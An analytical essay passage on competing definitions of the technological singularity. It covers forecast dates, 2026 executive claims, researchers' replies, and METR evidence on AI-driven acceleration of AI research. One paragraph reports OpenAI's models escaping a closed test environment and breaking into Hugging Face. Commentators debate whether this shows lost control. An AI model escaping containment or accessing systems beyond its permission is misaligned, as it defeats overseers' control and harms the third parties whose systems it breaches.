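Chalmers shows that an author can keep the word "singularity" by defining it at the start. He uses it only for an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not speed also increases explosively or anything becomes infinite. Sandberg also prefers sorting the meanings to abandoning the term. He worries that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it involves a mathematical infinity. A sentence of explanation can correct that misunderstanding without a new name, and readers who know only the new names would find it hard to follow sixty years of argument about the old one.

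"Singularity" can also name the claim that several changes will happen together. Someone who believes that strong AI will quickly lead to superintelligence, much faster progress and the failure of ordinary forecasts needs a word for the whole sequence, just as historians use "industrial revolution" for steam engines, factories and the growth of cities. The word is misleading when a writer has evidence for only one of these changes and lets readers assume the others.

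In 1998, Vinge considered replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence", which another contributor to Hanson's discussion had proposed, but he went on using the original term. He liked that "the transcendence" did not suggest that anything becomes infinite, but he noted that people sometimes associate transcendence with religion.

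## When does each definition place the singularity, and has any been met?

Writers who use the word "singularity" have given it dates ranging from the last century to the middle of this one. The dates differ partly because the writers disagree about how fast technology will improve, and partly because they are dating different events.

### Which event does a forecast date?

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1993 Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* points out that this period ended only a few years ago. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years away.

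The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would exist before 2010. In 1998 he expected human-level AI itself by 2040, and intelligence far beyond it by 2050.

Surveys of researchers usually ask about human-level AI. In four informal polls in 2012 and 2013, respondents gave it an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. In a later survey, 2,778 specialists gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047, according to *Чаках това през целия си живот* on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

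People who run AI companies give earlier dates. Vesti.bg reports that in 2025 Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, if pressed, gives 2028 as the year AI might start designing its own successors, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, more probably than not |
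| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI | 2040 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Intelligence far beyond human | 2050 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity, with intelligence multiplied a billionfold | 2045 |
| Four polls of researchers | 2012–13 | Human-level AI | 2040–2050, even chance |
| Survey of 2,778 specialists | 2023 | AI better than humans at every task | 2047, even chance |
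| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116, even chance |
| Altman | 2025 | AI smarter than humans in every field | 2030 |
| Clark | 2026 | AI that designs its own successors | 2028 |

The table gives a rough idea of how much the choice of event matters. When the same forecaster dates two events, the dates are 10 years apart for Moravec, 16 for Kurzweil and 69 for the specialists in the large survey. Kurzweil, Moravec and the polls date human-level AI between 2029 and 2050, a range of about twenty years. The comparison isn't exact, since a median doesn't show how widely the respondents disagreed. But two people who name different years for "the singularity" may agree about technology and be dating different events.

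A date for human-level AI also doesn't reveal whether the forecaster accepts Good's argument. A researcher could expect human-level AI by 2047 and still think that the singularity, in Good's sense, will never happen. In a 2017 email survey, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences rated how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". Half of those who answered leaned against the argument (24% said "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely"), 29% leaned towards it (12% said "quite likely" and 17% "likely"), and 21% said "about even". They answered years before ChatGPT, so the figures show opinion at that time.

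### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity had begun or was close. Demis Hassabis made the most cautious statement. According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, he said after Google's developer conference on 20 May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. (*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) places the phrase on a Stanford University podcast, so Hassabis may have used it more than once.) The phrase implies that the singularity has not yet arrived, so his remark is a forecast. On both the strong-AI account and Vinge's definition, it fits his expectation of AGI in 2028 or 2029.

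Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, yet he has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", The Week reports. These views are inconsistent under the strong-AI account, which defines the singularity as the arrival of AGI.

Elon Musk announced the singularity at least four times during the year. In January he said that "we have entered the singularity". On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a message about recent advances in AI. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the message mentioned an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment during a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In a post of 31 July, carried in *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) on the Chinese site 凤凰网, Musk gave as a reason that AI had already surpassed humans in many respects. On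 22 November he wrote that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity.

Musk's reason resembles Vinge's definition, but "many respects" is a much lower standard than every intellectual and creative dimension. His dates also conflict, because if superintelligence arrived in November, it cannot have started a singularity that was already under way by January. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that in the November post Musk neither named the model he had in mind nor offered specific evidence.

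Altman made the remark in an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying "We're now, like, in the singularity", and calling this the moment that he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they had talked about superintelligent AI without expecting to see it themselves, which suggests that Altman was using Vinge's definition.

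But Altman had given 2030 as the date when AI would surpass humans in every field, and in July he still described progress as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His statements are consistent if by "singularity" he means the period of rapid change leading up to superintelligence, as he did in "The Gentle Singularity". ABC News interprets his claim to mean that AI can now improve itself, though none of the remarks it quotes mentions self-improvement.

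Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in an August letter that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", while admitting that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Patrick Collison had opened a speech on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). The letter referred to a shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people start companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. This is a version of the accelerating-change account, and it requires no particular level of machine intelligence.

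Kahn reports that incorporations through one of Stripe's services more than doubled, new sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. These are large changes, but Stripe's customers are not a typical sample of the economy. They include 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of fifty leading AI firms, so Stripe's business would grow quickly in any AI boom. Kahn also cites an analysis of Census Bureau data that shows smaller changes. One-person firms have increased by 20% since 2025, while people have formed larger companies at about the same rate as before. That may be a real change in how people work, but it is far from the irreversible transformation of human life in Kurzweil's definition.

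The most carefully argued of the declarations is a lecture that Clark (2026) gave on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok and published in *Import AI 477*. He described the singularity as a large increase, caused by AI, in the pace of science and technology that makes it hard for people to keep up. He believed that convincing evidence of its start had appeared during 2026.

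Clark quoted Vinge in support, but the passage opens with "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", a condition that Clark's own definition leaves out. His definition requires only AI systems that speed up research, whether or not they surpass the researchers. He called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", yet he used it to predict the coming years, which the event-horizon account says nobody inside could do. He was not announcing Good's explosion either, since he gave 2028 as the date for machines that design their successors.

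Clark's examples come mainly from the past year. He said AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, helped design viruses and drugs, and operated laboratory equipment. He also said Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But he expected science as a whole to accelerate later, so his claim is that a change has started in a few fields and will spread.

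He also presented an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). That is growth of about 9% a year, which would double output in nearly eight years. Even this scenario is slower than Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which output doubles in four years.

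On the day of Musk's November post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving." Like Hassabis, he was making a forecast. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he thought upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities.

### The replies

Some of the researchers who responded to Altman judged his claim by the standard of recursive self-improvement. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told Business Insider that the world had not reached the threshold and he doubted Altman believed it had. Russell pointed out that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028, according to Shivam. This reply is strong if Altman meant an intelligence explosion, but weaker if he meant a period of fast change, which could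 start years before machines do most of the research.

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville objected to the looser meaning, saying, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He is right on Good's and Vinge's definitions. Someone who holds the accelerating-change account would reply that the word means sufficiently rapid progress, and no measurement could settle that disagreement.

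Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He added that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to carry what they learn from one job to the next, and compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is good evidence that Vinge's definition remains unmet, because ordinary people learn continually at work. It is weaker evidence against Good's mechanism, because a system that can't retain what it learns could still help design its successor if engineers trained its discoveries into the next model.

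Other replies concerned control. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman because he thought the break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything".

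Loss of control is not part of the definition in any of the main accounts. An intelligence explosion might produce the docile machine Good hoped for, and a program of modest ability can escape from a badly guarded computer. The break-in is evidence about security and the models' abilities, but it does not show whether a singularity has begun.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, though the Collisons and Clark have since explained what they mean by it. He tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology had not grown beyond human control, because people could still switch it off. He also thought that humans had not merged with machines and could still see some way into the future. As for Good's machine, he judged that current AI could do at most two of the ten tasks from his bet with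 Brundage. He made that count in the summer, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results.

In a reply published by the University of Sydney (2026), two of its professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, say the term "has a precise meaning". They attribute to Vinge a definition in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, setting off an acceleration that people can no longer predict or control. This definition combines a trigger, a mechanism, a pace and a consequence, whereas Vinge himself usually required only the trigger, greater-than-human intelligence. The more features a definition requires, the easier it is to show that events have not met it.

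### What do the measurements show?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of progress. It times people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then estimates each AI model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Shivam reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for a model released in March 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026. That is roughly a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings, in just under two years.

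Human working time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, AI systems could be improving faster after it passes 30 minutes than before.

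The task lengths are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 or 28 hours. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given level by about five months. This matters to anyone planning for next year, but it is small compared with the gaps between the dates the definitions give.

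The tasks that the measure leaves out matter more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

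The way companies train models may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs or a solution is correct, but finding out whether a new research direction was a good choice may take years.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even METR's figures for programming overstate AI's abilities. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has not released figures of the same quality, so his conclusion may not hold there.

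The most relevant measurement for Good's account is how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research, by the company's own rating and under human supervision. If human researchers still lead as much work as before and Claude's share is additional, the total is 1/0.74 times the old amount, or about 35% more. That would not double the pace of research unless Claude also made the human-led work much faster. Anthropic said at the time that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI.

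METR published an independent study of Anthropic on 5 November. It used an index that Anthropic builds from several tests, as Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the choice of method can shift the estimate further. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's role in the research, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

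The two findings are compatible, because the figure of 1.9 includes speed-up from every cause. If AI accounted for 60% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have produced a speed-up of about 1.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. If it keeps rising by 30, progress is faster but still linear. In an explosion, the annual gain would keep growing, perhaps to 60 points and then 120. METR compared one period with another, so it found a single change of pace, which is consistent with either outcome.

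Release dates give some evidence about whether the generations are getting shorter. Shivam, citing figures compiled by Forbes, reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73. Each interval was about 40% as long as the one before. If that ratio had continued, the next two intervals would have been about 29 and 12 days, and infinitely many models would have fitted into the next seven weeks. But by July 2026, the average interval for the year so far was about 60 days. Companies choose release dates and version numbers partly for marketing, so these are only rough measures of a generation. Still, the shortening seems to have slowed, as it would if generations had a minimum length.

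### Testing each definition

The table gives a verdict for each account on the public evidence up to the end of November 2026.

| Account | Required event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good, strictly | An ultraintelligent machine designs better ones | Unmet |
| Good, loosely | Machines improve machines at an ever faster rate | Undecided |
| Vinge | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Unmet |
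| Event horizon, strictly | Nobody can predict the future at all | Unmet |
| Event horizon, loosely | Long-range forecasts fail | Undecidable until the forecasts come due |
| Strong AI | A machine matches humans across intellectual tasks | Depends on the test |
| Accelerating change, strictly | Technology transforms human life irreversibly, at great speed | Unmet |
| Accelerating change, loosely | People struggle to keep up with progress in some field | Met in mathematics |

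Vinge gave a proof of the Riemann conjecture as an example of how people might recognise the singularity. The Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof with Claude, but it was still unverified on 22 November, according to Common Dreams. The human contribution would not disqualify the result, because Vinge's 1993 list of possible routes to the singularity included people working so closely with computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. But a correct proof would show superhuman ability in only one field, and Vinge required minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. AI systems appear to fall short of this standard, since METR's staff could not use any of the tests the systems designed for them.

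The same evidence counts against Good's definition having been met, if it is read strictly, since an ultraintelligent machine must also surpass everyone at everything. The strong-AI account has a lower standard, but whether current systems meet it depends on which humans they have to match and at which tasks, as the argument about GPT-6 Astra showed.

The strict event-horizon account fails for the simpler reason that the executives who say humanity has entered the singularity still make forecasts, and some trends, including the growth of METR's horizons, have continued roughly as forecasters expected. It is harder to say whether long-range forecasts have started to fail. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, described AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Based on METR's study of Anthropic, thezvi judges progress to be several months ahead of that scenario, while Naam, looking at work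 inside OpenAI, concludes that the scenario greatly overestimated what AI can do. They disagree about which data to use, and that kind of uncertainty existed long before machines could do research.

Clark's version of accelerating change comes closest to being true in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that some mathematicians expect to need months or even years to work through the proofs, so people in the field are already struggling to keep up. Other sciences may not follow as quickly, because a mathematician can check a proof at a desk, whereas a new drug has to go through trials in people. If mathematics alone were enough, the singularity would also be a much smaller event than the one Kurzweil described. No measurement shows anything close to the billionfold increase in intelligence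 that he expects.

Forecasters expect the loose reading of Good's account to become easier to judge soon. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI would speed up research gradually, gave three lectures in November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks that AI will probably begin to automate AI research within a year or two, as it has already begun to automate mathematics, and that its abilities will then improve much faster. On a naive extrapolation of METR's figures, thezvi puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both forecasts will have failed if progress at the leading laboratories has not sped up again by the end of 2028.
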